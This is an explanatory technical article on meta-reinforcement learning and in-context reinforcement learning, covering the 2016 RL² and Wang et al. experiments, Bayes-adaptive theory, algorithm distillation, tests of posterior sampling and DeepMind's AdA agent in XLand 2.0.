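# Agents that adapt across attempts without weight updates, and how to evaluate them

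## Tasks, trials and learning without weight changes

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. After training, the weights of its neural network stay fixed. The agent can still improve over several attempts at an unfamiliar task because it keeps a record of earlier attempts and uses it to choose its actions. Two research groups showed this in 2016 with mazes and simple gambling games. In 2023, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) extended the method to a large simulated 3D world, and by 2025 researchers were training language models in a similar way.

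In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) illustrate the idea with a robot cook that has to find the pots, spices and utensils in a kitchen where it has never worked. Training the robot there from scratch would take too long, and its random movements early in training could be dangerous. Its makers could train it in one kitchen and then fine-tune it in the new one, but nothing in the original training would prepare it for the fine-tuning. Meta-RL would instead train it in many different kitchens, so that it learns how to get to know a new one. Beck and colleagues admit that the example is aspirational, since actual work in robotics has dealt with more limited problems of handling objects and walking.

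### Agents, rewards and what the agent cannot see

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. An *agent* (the robot) acts in an *environment* (the kitchen). At each step the environment is in some *state*, which here means the position of the robot and of every object in the room. The agent takes an *action*, such as opening a drawer, the state changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number. Suppose the robot gets one point when dinner is ready and loses a little for every second that passes. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its *policy*, usually a probability for each possible action given what the agent has to go on. The aim, in the formulation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, is a policy π that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

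V(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step. Many papers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later.

In the simplest case, such as a chessboard, each observation reveals the whole state. In a *partially observable* problem, some of the state is hidden. A kitchen robot's camera, for example, shows a closed cabinet door but not the pot behind it. The agent can then no longer choose well from the current observation alone. If it has already opened the left-hand cabinet, it needs some record of having done so.

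That trace can be stored in the agent's weights or in its context. The policy is now nearly always a neural network, and the network's *weights* are the numbers that training sets. Choosing an action takes one forward pass through the network. Changing the weights normally takes a backward pass as well, which requires much more memory and computation in a large network. A robot whose makers retrain it overnight on the day's recordings has learned through its weights. The agent's *context* is whatever it carries forward while the weights stay fixed: past observations, actions and rewards, and any notes it wrote. In a recurrent network, which feeds its own internal activity back into itself at every step, the context is that activity. In a language model, it is text in the prompt. A robot that goes straight to the right cabinet because it opened that cabinet ten minutes ago has learned through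 its context.

### Trials and episodes

Suppose the robot cooks the same dish in the same kitchen three times, and someone puts everything back in its place after each attempt. Each attempt, from reset to end, is a *trial*. An *episode* is a series of k trials on the same task, so these three attempts make up one episode with k = 3. The robot keeps its context through the resets between trials and loses it when the episode ends.

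These definitions come from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, where DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used them for AdA. Much of the literature reverses the two terms. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) defines a trial as the whole series and an episode as a single attempt. Beck and colleagues follow that convention, as do Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, which introduced LaMer, a method for training language-model agents across attempts. The AdA team knowingly reversed the older convention, explaining in a footnote that their "trial" is closer to how researchers who study human behaviour use the word. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) use "episode" for the whole series, as AdA does, but in their gambling experiments a "trial" is a single pull of a lever.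 A "success rate per episode" can therefore refer to single attempts in one paper and whole series of attempts in another.

### The two loops

Meta-RL involves two learning processes, one inside the other. The *outer loop* is ordinary reinforcement learning, which is slow and needs a lot of data. It draws a task from a *task distribution* (the range of tasks and how often each comes up), lets the agent work on it for an episode, adjusts the weights to increase the reward from similar episodes, then repeats with another task. The *inner loop* is the learning within one episode, on one task. In the agents discussed here, it happens entirely in the context. In other work, the inner loop also changes the weights, by taking a few steps of gradient descent on the new task.

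Beck and colleagues state the relation compactly. A reinforcement learning algorithm is a function f that takes in the data gathered so far and gives back a policy. People normally write f by hand. Meta-RL learns f, or part of it, by choosing weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[G_K + G_(K+1) + … ]

where G_i is the discounted sum of rewards in trial i, counting from zero, and the expectation runs over tasks from the distribution and over the episodes that the agent plays on them. The sum extends to the last trial of the episode. The number K says how many trials at the start are free. With K = 0 every trial counts, so the robot has to cook reasonably well while it is still finding out where things are. With K = 1 it can spend the whole first trial opening cabinets, at no cost to its score. The two settings produce different agents, because free trials make risky exploration worth learning.

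In meta-RL, the agent has an incentive to explore, even though nobody tells it to, because the hidden part of the state includes which task it faces, such as which of the possible kitchens it is in. The theory of partially observable problems implies that the best policy must depend on the history of the episode or on an adequate summary of it, such as a probability for each possible task. An agent that trains for reward over the whole episode therefore gains from actions that reveal the task, even when those actions earn no immediate reward.

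Meta-RL needs much more training data than training on a single task, and the learned algorithm fits the tasks it was trained on, so it may do badly on others. Beck and colleagues describe meta-RL as trading training efficiency and some generality for efficiency at test time.

### The 2016 experiments

Duan and colleagues called their method RL² because it uses one reinforcement learning algorithm to learn another. A general-purpose "slow" algorithm trains the weights of a recurrent network, and the network's activity then carries out the "fast" algorithm. At each step the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward for that action and a flag that marks the end of a trial. Its memory persists across trials on the same task and resets for each new task. The slow algorithm maximises reward over the entire episode.

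In their maze experiment, the agent sees a small maze from the inside and has to find a target, losing a little reward at each step. It gets two trials with the walls and the target in the same places. The agent trained on 1,000 random mazes and was tested on another 1,000. In the small mazes, the average length of a successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first trial to 39.1 in the second, about a quarter shorter, with the weights unchanged. In 91.7% of those mazes, the second path was no longer than the first. In larger mazes, which the agent had never trained on, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8.

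The success rate barely changed, rising from 99.3% to 99.6% in the small mazes and falling from 97.1% to 96.7% in the large ones even as the paths got shorter. Recording only whether the agent reached the target would have missed the learning.

When Duan and colleagues let the agent continue for five trials in the small mazes, its later paths were between 42.6 and 43.9 steps long, a little worse than the second. The agent sometimes found the target in the first trial and then searched for it from scratch in the second. The figures come from the best of several training runs, which varied greatly.

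Wang and colleagues independently developed much the same design and named it *deep meta-reinforcement learning*. They list its components as a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning, a set of related tasks, and an input that includes the last action and its reward. When they withheld the reward from the network's input in their gambling tasks, performance dropped to chance.

In one of those tasks, the agent can give up immediate reward for information. It has five pulls on a machine with eleven levers. One lever pays 5, nine pay 1, and the eleventh pays at most 1, but the amount identifies the lever that pays 5. On the first pull, the eleventh lever pays 0.55 on average, and any other lever pays 1.4. The trained agent pulls the eleventh lever once, then pulls the best lever for the rest of the episode. Two standard hand-written algorithms that Wang and colleagues ran on the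 same task couldn't exploit the connection between the levers.

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt a classic experiment on monkeys by the psychologist Harry Harlow. Harlow showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it, and replaced both objects with new ones after a few rounds. Practised monkeys guessed on the first round with each new pair and were right from then on. The network learned to do the same with pairs of photographs it had not seen in training, although only 43% of the training runs with the better of two network designs succeeded. In a maze experiment that they borrowed from related work, the agent needed about 100 steps to reach the goal for the first time in an episode and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory showed no such drop, but it also received no reward or action as input, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect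 of memory.

The lever experiments also showed a drawback of specialisation. Agents trained on pairs of levers with linked odds did well on other linked pairs, but did worse on independent levers than agents without that training. The outer loop had produced a learning algorithm with the assumptions of its training tasks built in.

### In-context reinforcement learning

This behaviour is now called *in-context reinforcement learning*. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) dates the term to 2023 and the phenomenon to the two papers of 2016. In its definition, the policy π(a | s, C) depends on the context C as well as the state s, and earns high rewards with fixed weights on tasks that differ from those in training. The characteristic sign is *in-context improvement*, meaning that performance rises as information about the task accumulates in the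 context.

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, use a stricter condition, which is that the context must contain evidence the model can use to improve its later decisions on the task. A prompt alone does not meet this condition, since every language model has one. The evidence can include demonstrations, retrieved memories and summaries, but they note that any of it can become outdated. If the kitchen's owner rearranges the cabinets, the robot's record of the old arrangement hurts its performance. The simplest tests avoid this problem because the task stays the same within an episode as defined above.

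In *direct* in-context reinforcement learning, as *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) defines it, the language model's prompt for trial t contains the task description followed by the full text of trials 1 to t − 1, each with its reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with two more familiar cases. In *in-weights learning*, the model has the right answer from training. In *in-context learning*, it gets the answer from a few worked examples that someone else put in the prompt. The robot uses in-weights learning if it knows from training that pots are usually kept near the stove, in-context learning if it finds a note on the counter about where this family keeps them, and in-context reinforcement learning if it opens the doors to find out.

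The mechanism inside the network is less certain. Moeini and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that the forward pass carries out a reinforcement learning algorithm. They mention a more modest possibility for the early agents, which did well only on tasks close to their training tasks. In this account, the network identifies the training task that the new one most resembles and behaves as it would there. Both accounts predict improvement over the first few trials, so observing that improvement does not show which is correct. For frozen language models, the full title of *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* places the direct method closer to in-context learning than to reinforcement learning.

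### Open-ended task spaces

The more varied the training tasks, the less an agent can rely on recognising them. This is one reason researchers want task spaces that are *open-ended*, meaning too large for anyone to list and varied enough that new tasks keep requiring new behaviour. AdA's simulated world allows more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, but the count alone doesn't show that they are varied in this way, since a world could reach that number by changing only superficial details such as the colour of objects.

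*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) uses "open-ended" in a different sense, to describe a system, and only relative to an observer who watches what it produces and tries to predict what comes next. The output must be *novel*, meaning that however much the observer has seen, a model based on those observations will find some later items even less predictable. It must also be *learnable*, meaning that seeing more of the history makes any given later item easier to predict. A television showing random static fails on novelty once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails on learnability, because the past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

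Hughes and colleagues apply this test to AdA, taking as the output the successive versions of the agent during training. A human observer would keep discovering new abilities in it, but for only about a month of training. After that novelty levels off, which they put down to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network. So AdA trained in an "open-ended task space" and was itself open-ended for a month or so, and there is no contradiction in that. (They also give the number of task variants as 25 billion, far below 10⁴⁰. The smaller figure is perhaps the size of the pool that DeepMind sampled in advance for training.)

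This raises the question of where such adaptation comes from, since the 2016 agents adapted only on tasks much like those they had practised. Another question is how to measure it, since even in a small maze the success rate did not change while the agent learned.

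## What separates an adaptive agent from a fixed policy

The 2016 maze agents took shorter paths in their second trial because they carried over information from the first. The effect of this memory is easy to calculate in a task with four identical-looking levers, where the agent pulls one lever per trial. A random draw before each episode picks the lever that gives a reward of 1 in every trial of that episode, and the other three give nothing.

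### The four-lever task

A *fixed policy* sees only the present trial. Every trial looks the same, so all it can have is a probability of pulling each lever, p₁ to p₄, and these add up to 1. If lever j pays, the policy succeeds with probability p_j. Each lever pays in a quarter of all episodes, so the average rate of success is

¼ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) = ¼

in every trial, whatever the four probabilities are. A policy that always pulls lever 1 wins every trial in a quarter of the episodes and none in the others. A policy that pulls at random wins scattered trials in most episodes, with the same average. Only prior knowledge could raise it. If lever 1 paid in 40% of episodes and training had built that into the weights, the policy could succeed 40% of the time, but no more often in the tenth trial than in the first.

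An *adaptive agent* sees the whole history of the episode, so it can avoid levers that failed and stay with the winning lever once it finds it. Suppose it always does both. The winning lever is equally likely to be first, second, third or fourth in the order the agent would try them. The agent succeeds in trial k if it finds the winning lever on or before that trial, so its probability of success is k/4 in each of the first four trials and 1 after that.

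Without prior knowledge, no agent can succeed in trial k with probability above k/4, because it can have tried at most k of the four levers by then. An agent with a poorer memory can do worse and still be adaptive. One that repeats a success but forgets its failures succeeds in trial k with probability 1 − (3/4)^k.

| Agent | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
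| Repeats a success, forgets failures | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Repeats a success, remembers failures | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

### What "fixed" excludes

The adaptive agent is also fixed in one sense, because its weights don't change and the same history always produces the same probabilities for its next action. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, describe a recurrent network with fixed weights and a fixed starting memory as a state machine, which moves from one internal state to the next according to its input. They say this machine can be seen as an adaptive policy or as a learning algorithm. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, define an algorithm as a policy that depends on a history long enough to span several rounds of learning.

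An adaptive agent and a fixed policy are both fixed functions, but only the adaptive agent's inputs include information from earlier trials. A fixed policy can still use memory within a trial. For example, a kitchen robot that remembers which cabinets it has opened today, but forgets them all at the reset, still has a fixed policy. A fixed policy can also be random. A policy that pulls levers at random behaves differently from trial to trial, but its probabilities stay the same.

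An agent can change its behaviour between trials without being adaptive. For example, it might pull lever 1 in the first trial, lever 2 in the second and so on, regardless of the results. This agent must keep count of the trials, so it carries something over and isn't strictly a fixed policy. But it isn't adaptive either, because nothing that happens in a trial affects what it does next, and it succeeds with probability 1/4 in each trial.

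The distinction also depends on where the trials begin and end. If a researcher treated the whole episode as one long trial, the adaptive agent would be a fixed policy for that longer problem, and which lever gives the reward would be a hidden part of the state. The outer loop of meta-RL uses this framing during training.

### The Bayes-adaptive ideal

The best strategy for four levers is easy to guess, but most tasks call for a general recipe. The ideal agent keeps a probability for each task it might be facing and updates these with Bayes' rule:

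P(task | history) ∝ P(task) × P(history | task)

where P(task) is the *prior*, the probability before any evidence, and P(task | history) is the *posterior*. With four levers, the agent starts with a probability of 1/4 for each. If lever 1 fails, that result had probability 0 if lever 1 is the paying one and probability 1 otherwise. After rescaling so that the numbers add up to 1, the posterior is 0 for lever 1 and 1/3 for each of the others.

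The agent also has to choose its actions, and an action can bring both reward and information. Researchers call this the *Bayes-adaptive* decision problem. If b stands for the agent's current probabilities and n for the number of trials left, the value of the best strategy is

V_n(b) = max over actions of E[r + V_(n−1)(b′)], with V_0 = 0

where r is the reward for the action and b′ is the posterior after seeing its result. Information counts because it changes b′, and so the rewards that the agent can expect later.

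In the plain four-lever task, the lever most likely to give a reward is also the most informative one to try. This can change if we add a fifth lever that always gives 0.3. With one trial left, the agent should choose this safe lever, since an unknown lever has an expected reward of only 0.25. With two trials left, choosing the safe lever twice earns 0.6. If the agent tries an unknown lever first, it has a 1/4 chance of finding the rewarding one and earning 2 over both trials. Otherwise, it earns nothing in the first trial and has a 1/3 chance of earning 1 in the second by trying another unknown lever, which is slightly better than taking the safe 0.3. The expected total is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.75, so the agent should explore first, even though the safe lever is better for the first trial alone.

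*Thompson sampling* is a simpler strategy. The agent draws one task at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that were the true task. With four levers this also succeeds with probability k/4, because the agent always pulls a lever that has not failed. But it only takes actions that might be the best, so it never acts just to gather information. It never pulls the safe fifth lever, since some other lever pays more in every possible task. In the eleven-lever experiment of 2016, it would likewise never pull the lever whose payment identifies the best one, because that lever is never the best itself.

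### Why meta-training approaches the ideal

Computing the ideal strategy is usually impossible because there are too many possible tasks and histories. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that meta-training can approximate it without anyone programming Bayes' rule into the network.

Their argument rests on the fact that during training the network never observes which task the outer loop has drawn. Consider all the training episodes in which the network first pulled lever 1 and got nothing. Levers 2, 3 and 4 each pay in a third of these episodes, which is exactly the posterior. The network has seen the same history in all of them, so it has to respond the same way in each, and the response with the lowest average loss is the one that suits those proportions. Because the proportions already match the posterior, the network only has to fit the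 training data to respond as Bayes' rule would require.

Ortega and colleagues begin with networks that predict the next item in a sequence. If a coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the ideal forecast after h heads in n tosses gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so h and n are a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps everything in the history relevant to the task. They trained a small recurrent network on such sequences and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a grid much like the grid of counts that the theory predicts.

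Choosing actions is harder because nobody can supply the best exploratory actions as examples. Training has to improve the policy while the network is still learning what each history implies. Training can instead produce a Thompson sampler if an expert who knows the task supplies the right action and the network learns to predict that action from the history alone.

The argument holds only if the network can represent the ideal strategy and training finds it. Ortega and colleagues call the second condition a very strong assumption. The memory must also be large enough for the sufficient statistic and start each episode in the same state, and the training distribution must include the true task. For histories that never came up in training, such as longer ones, the behaviour depends on how the network generalises. In the worst case, where no two histories have the same implications, the number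 of cases to learn grows exponentially with episode length.

Mikulik and colleagues checked the theory on 14 tasks where they could compute the ideal agent's behavior: ten prediction tasks and four tasks with two levers, each lasting 20 steps. They trained each recurrent network ten times from different starting weights. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agent's.

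They also compared the agents' internal states by training a second network to translate one agent's states into the other's, then checking whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translation from the trained network to the ideal agent worked well. The reverse was sometimes inaccurate, probably because the network keeps more information than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts, so they put the ideal agent in the same state, but they may put the network in two different ones. Similarity between the states was weak evidence by itself, because even untrained networks often scored well on it. Untrained networks tend to give each history its own state, which preserves the information even though they don't use it.

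These results support the theory where its assumptions hold. Mikulik and colleagues point out that in more complex tasks, the network may be unable to implement the ideal strategy, or training may produce a different one.

### Imitating recorded learning

Meta-RL gets an adaptive agent by rewarding it for doing well over many tasks. *Algorithm distillation*, which Laskin and colleagues introduced, gets one by imitation. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm first learns many separate tasks from scratch, changing its weights in the usual way, and a log records every observation, action and reward from its clumsy beginnings to its final competence. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns to predict each action from the part of the log that precedes it. Its loss is

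L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(a_t | h_(t−1), o_t)

summed over the steps of all the logs, where h is the history so far and o_t is the current observation. The policy in the log keeps improving, so accurate prediction requires the transformer to output something slightly better than what it has just seen. On a new task, the transformer acts and fills its context with its own results. If it has learned the pattern, it improves from trial to trial with its weights unchanged.

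The context has to cover several trials, or it would contain no improvement to imitate. The logs also have to come from an agent that was still learning. Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of network on logs from experts that had already mastered their tasks, and in their ten-lever experiment it did poorly on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of tasks. They chose their other test tasks so that the agent could not easily tell from its observations what to do. In one of them, the agent knows its position on a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps per trial to find an invisible goal. The reward is its only sign that it has arrived.

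A meta-RL agent explores because exploring raises its reward later in the episode, while a distilled agent explores because it imitates a source algorithm that explored. If the source algorithm often went back to failed levers, a distilled agent that imitates it faithfully will do the same and fall short of k/4. Meta-RL would train this habit away because it lowers reward. Laskin and colleagues treat the final performance of RL², which can act in the tasks during training, as a rough upper limit for their own method.

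Laskin and colleagues found that a distilled agent can still learn faster than the algorithm it was distilled from. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) describes one way to achieve this, which is to keep only every nth trial in the training logs so that the improvement between neighbouring trials is larger. According to Moeini and colleagues, Kirsch and colleagues showed in 2023 that the rate of improvement in the training logs directly affects how fast the agent improves on a new task.

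Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, find it unsurprising that a network trained to imitate a learning algorithm behaves like one. They find it more surprising that meta-RL produces the same behavior, since it only trains the network to choose good actions or predict rewards well.

### Testing for posterior sampling

A third kind of training also uses imitation, but the network imitates the right answer instead of the learning process. The *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT), from 2023, learns to predict the best action for a task from a history of actions and rewards in that task. This is close to Ortega and colleagues' recipe for a Thompson sampler, and other researchers have proved that DPT carries out posterior sampling if the network is expressive enough and the training data are unlimited. *Is In-Context Reinforcement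 Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this holds for networks that people can train in practice.

Chen and colleagues derived two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet. One is that histories with the same sufficient statistic lead to the same action probabilities. When each lever's payments are independent of the others', the statistic consists of the number of pulls and the total reward for each lever. They changed histories without changing these numbers, either by sorting the pulls from the lowest reward to the highest or by replacing a lever's individual rewards with its average plus noise that sums to zero. They then checked whether the action probabilities shifted on average.

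The other condition is the *martingale property*, which says that beliefs must not drift in a predictable direction. A forecaster who expects to raise her estimate of the chance of rain later should already raise it now. Testing this requires a model that can continue a history by generating both actions and rewards. Its action probabilities, averaged over many such continuations, should equal the ones it started with. DPT predicts only actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward, and GDPT predicts the next action and reward in the history.

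The experiments used three kinds of lever task: levers whose rewards have bell-shaped noise, levers whose rewards are 0 or 1, and levers whose rewards are linked through known features. The histories had 25 to 500 pulls. Each test of the first condition used 5,000 histories, and each martingale test used 5,000 continuations of a single history.

All three models failed every test of the first condition. DPT′ also failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two. Chen and colleagues then rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the pulls could not affect them. This necessarily removed the effect of sorting, but both models still failed the tests with replaced rewards, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests. Yet GDPT earned nearly as much as Thompson sampling in the tasks with bell-shaped noise, so performing as well as a posterior sampler does not prove that a model is doing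 posterior sampling.

It is less clear how serious the violations are. With 5,000 samples, a test can detect a very small shift, so the tiny p-values that Chen and colleagues report are strong evidence that a shift exists but don't show that it is large. The altered histories also have to differ from the training data, since otherwise the average shift would be zero by symmetry, but the theory guarantees ideal behaviour only on the kind of histories that training covers. For DPT′, some of the drift may even result from the model's design, because it learns to predict the reward of the best lever and then treats that prediction as the result of an ordinary pull. GDPT avoids this problem but still failed the test nearly every time.

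The results are compatible with those of Mikulik and colleagues, who studied recurrent networks trained for reward on short tasks. When they compared behaviour in their lever tasks, they counted a departure from the ideal only if it changed the reward. Chen and colleagues counted any systematic change in the action probabilities, and they tested only small transformers trained by supervised learning. A network can apparently earn almost as much as a Bayesian agent without following Bayes' rule exactly. It is unknown whether agents trained by meta-RL would pass Chen and colleagues' tests.

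### Recognising a task and learning one

The ideal agent in the four-lever task only has to find out which of four familiar tasks it faces, which sounds more like recognition than learning. In the Bayesian account there is no sharp line between the two. The agent applies Bayes' rule to a short list of memorised tasks, and the same kind of calculation applied to every possible bias of a coin would look like learning.

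The difference matters when the test task was not among the training tasks. Suppose the rewarded lever was always 1, 2 or 3 in training but is lever 4 in the test. An agent that only recognises familiar tasks rules out all three, after which Bayes' rule gives it no basis for choosing another lever. An agent that has learned the rule "try whatever has not failed yet" tries lever 4 next and finds the reward. If the second agent always tries lever 4 last, both agents score the same on every training task, so only an unfamiliar task can distinguish them.

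Laskin and colleagues came close to such a test with their ten-lever task. The rewards favoured the odd-numbered levers 95% of the time in training and the even-numbered levers 95% of the time in the test. Algorithm distillation and RL² both learned well on tasks like those in training, but algorithm distillation did better than RL² after the reversal. Wang, Chandra and Zhang argue from this experiment that the network cannot merely have memorised its training tasks. They write that the only plausible explanation seems to be that it carries out some reinforcement learning process as it reads the context.

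That conclusion is a little too strong. The even-numbered levers were apparently the better ones in about 5% of the training, so the test reversed the frequencies without introducing anything entirely new. A Bayesian agent with the training prior would start with odds of 19 to 1 against the even-numbered levers, which a modest amount of evidence can overturn. The experiment therefore rules out an agent that rigidly prefers odd-numbered levers, but not one that recognises which of many learned tasks it faces. An agent can also combine recognition with imitation. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) analyses a distilled model as first inferring the task from the history, then acting as the source algorithm would on that task.

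Other work examines whether a network can run a learning algorithm. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, show that a simplified transformer can carry out two standard reinforcement learning methods exactly, given the right weights. They also prove that training it to imitate a teacher converges on such weights, provided that it starts near them and the training tasks are rich enough. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) distilled three algorithms into transformers: Q-learning, which repeatedly revises its estimate of each action's value; a standard method for lever tasks; and a Bayesian method for active learning, in which the learner chooses what data to ask for. The experiments compared the models' actions and also the quantities that each algorithm tracks. The trained models did far better than random ones,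 but on longer tasks than those in training, the Q-learning model deteriorated more than the other two.

All of these networks were trained to copy an algorithm. Wang, Chandra and Zhang study training without one, in a narrow case where the network predicts how much reward a given policy will earn and doesn't choose actions itself. They prove that one of the best possible settings of a simplified transformer's weights makes each layer perform one step of a standard learning method. They don't prove that training will find this setting rather than another that is equally good. Moeini and colleagues still consider it an open problem to explain why recent agents handle unfamiliar tasks better than those of 2016 did.

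## How training on a vast range of tasks produced an adaptive agent

The agents of 2016 could adapt to new mazes and new sets of levers, but only within those narrow families. DeepMind's AdA kept their basic method but used a much larger network, a transformer for memory, and billions of training tasks in a simulated 3D world. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* concludes that AdA adapts to new tasks in that world about as quickly as people do. The evidence for this is fairly good. There is much less evidence that scale and variety lead to open-ended capability, and several of the paper's experiments count against it.

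### The rules of XLand 2.0

AdA trained in XLand 2.0, an extension of the environment in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A task in XLand combines a *world* (the terrain and the objects in it), a *game* and sometimes a second player. The game sets a goal, such as holding a black cube or having a yellow sphere within a metre of a purple pyramid. The agent earns reward on every frame in which the goal is met, so it earns more if it reaches the goal sooner.

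Version 2.0 added *production rules*, each with a condition and a list of products. For example, if the condition is that a yellow sphere is near a black cube, bringing the two together makes both vanish and the products appear. If the list is empty, the objects vanish and nothing replaces them.

The agent always knows its goal, but the simulator can hide the rules in three ways. It can hide a whole rule, so the agent knows only that the rule exists. It can hide one kind of object wherever that object occurs in the rules. Or it can hide the relation, so the agent knows which objects matter but not whether to hold them, bring them together or do something else.

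A program generates the single-player tasks. It picks a random goal and builds a chain of one to four rules that must fire in order to produce the objects for that goal. It puts the ingredients for the first rule into the world, along with up to ten distractor objects. Then it adds *dead ends*, which are rules that use up distractors or necessary ingredients and produce only more distractors. Triggering a dead end can make the task impossible until the next reset, so an agent that combines everything within reach will often fail.

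The figure of 10⁴⁰ possible tasks is a rough lower bound on the combinations of goals and rules. AdA trained on a tiny part of this space. DeepMind drew a pool of 25 billion tasks in advance by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, which explains the smaller figure that Hughes and colleagues give. The pool is less varied than its size suggests, because the same worlds and games recur in different pairings and all the games use the same four shapes, three colours and handful of relations.

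### Wrong Pair Disappears

One of DeepMind's hand-designed tasks, Wrong Pair Disappears, shows what AdA has to learn within an episode. The goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One of two hidden rules creates the cube from the right objects, and the other destroys objects the agent needs to make it. The terrain limits the agent's view and has drops it can't climb back up.

Every trial in XLand lasts a fixed time, between 10 and 40 seconds depending on the task. An agent that triggers the wrong rule therefore loses the rest of the trial, but it learns which combination to avoid. The reset then puts everything back in place, except that the agent may face a different direction, and AdA keeps its memory from one trial to the next.

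In episodes of one or two trials, AdA tries combinations until it finds the solution or runs into the dead end. When it has more trials, it goes on to collect the right objects by a shorter route and combine them sooner. In the last of eight trials, it scores close to a copy of AdA whose weights DeepMind had tuned on the test tasks.

The team calls the early behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration". The phrase fairly describes how the agent moves, but it isn't evidence that the network explicitly represents hypotheses.

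### How DeepMind trained AdA

The outer loop is the meta-RL loop described earlier, except that it also picks k, the number of trials in each episode, from 1 to 6. A curriculum selects tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, since most random tasks would be too hard or too easy for it to learn anything from.

At each step, the network combines a small first-person image (72 × 96 pixels) with the goal, the visible rules, its last action and reward, and the time and number of trials left. These inputs go into a *Transformer-XL*, a type of transformer that stores its internal activity from earlier steps. A transformer can look up individual past steps through a mechanism called *attention*, whereas the recurrent networks of 2016 had to compress the past into one running summary.

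Each of AdA's six layers stores its activity from the last 300 steps. That activity already reflects earlier steps, so information can in theory reach back 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps. AdA takes 7.5 steps per second, so this is four minutes, or six trials of the maximum length.

The learning algorithm is *Muesli*, which trains the policy together with a model of what will happen next. At each step t, the network predicts rewards r̂, values v̂ (expected future reward) and its own action probabilities π̂ for the present and the next four steps. Training reduces three errors, each summed over i = 0 to 4:

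reward error = Σ (r̂_i − r_(t+i))²

value error = Σ (v̂_i − G_(t+i))²

policy error = Σ KL(π*_(t+i) ‖ π̂_i)

Here r is the reward the agent received, and G is an estimate of the future reward from that point. π* is an improved version of the current policy that gives more probability to actions that look better than average. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ.

DeepMind also used *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another. The team first trained a smaller teacher, with 23 million parameters in its transformer. For the first four billion steps of AdA's training, an extra loss pulled AdA's action probabilities towards the teacher's for the same history. AdA still chose its own actions during this period, and afterwards it trained without the teacher.

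*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), a survey of the work that led to AdA, presents AdA as a transformer version of VariBAD, a method that trains a network to produce an explicit probability distribution over the tasks it might face. This doesn't fit DeepMind's own account, which describes AdA as building on RL² and lists VariBAD among the alternatives. Any estimate AdA has of its task is implicit in its memory.

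The main single-player agent had 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in its transformer. After one week of training for the teacher, the agent trained for 100 billion steps over four weeks on 64 of Google's TPUv3 devices, and it was still improving at the end. At XLand's 30 frames per second, 100 billion frames would last more than a century. "Human timescale" describes how quickly AdA adapts after training, not how long the training took.

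### Results on new tasks

DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with terrain and games it had not seen in training. Episodes had 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials, and 8 and 13 were more than in any training episode. The score was the reward in the last trial divided by an estimate of the best possible reward for the task.

AdA scored higher when it had more trials on over 80% of the tasks. The biggest improvement came from the second trial. In episodes with a single trial, AdA did as well as an agent that had trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt did not lower its score on the first attempt.

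DeepMind also trained a larger agent, with 533 million parameters in total, on a mixture of single-player tasks and tasks for two cooperating players. It improved with more trials on almost 90% of the two-player test tasks. In one hand-made task, two copies of the agent learned within an episode to pass objects to each other over a wall. On 216 test tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies together did much better than one copy with a partner that acted at random. The team takes this as a sign that the copies divide the work. But a random partner can get in the way, for example by making the task impossible to finish, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of cooperation.

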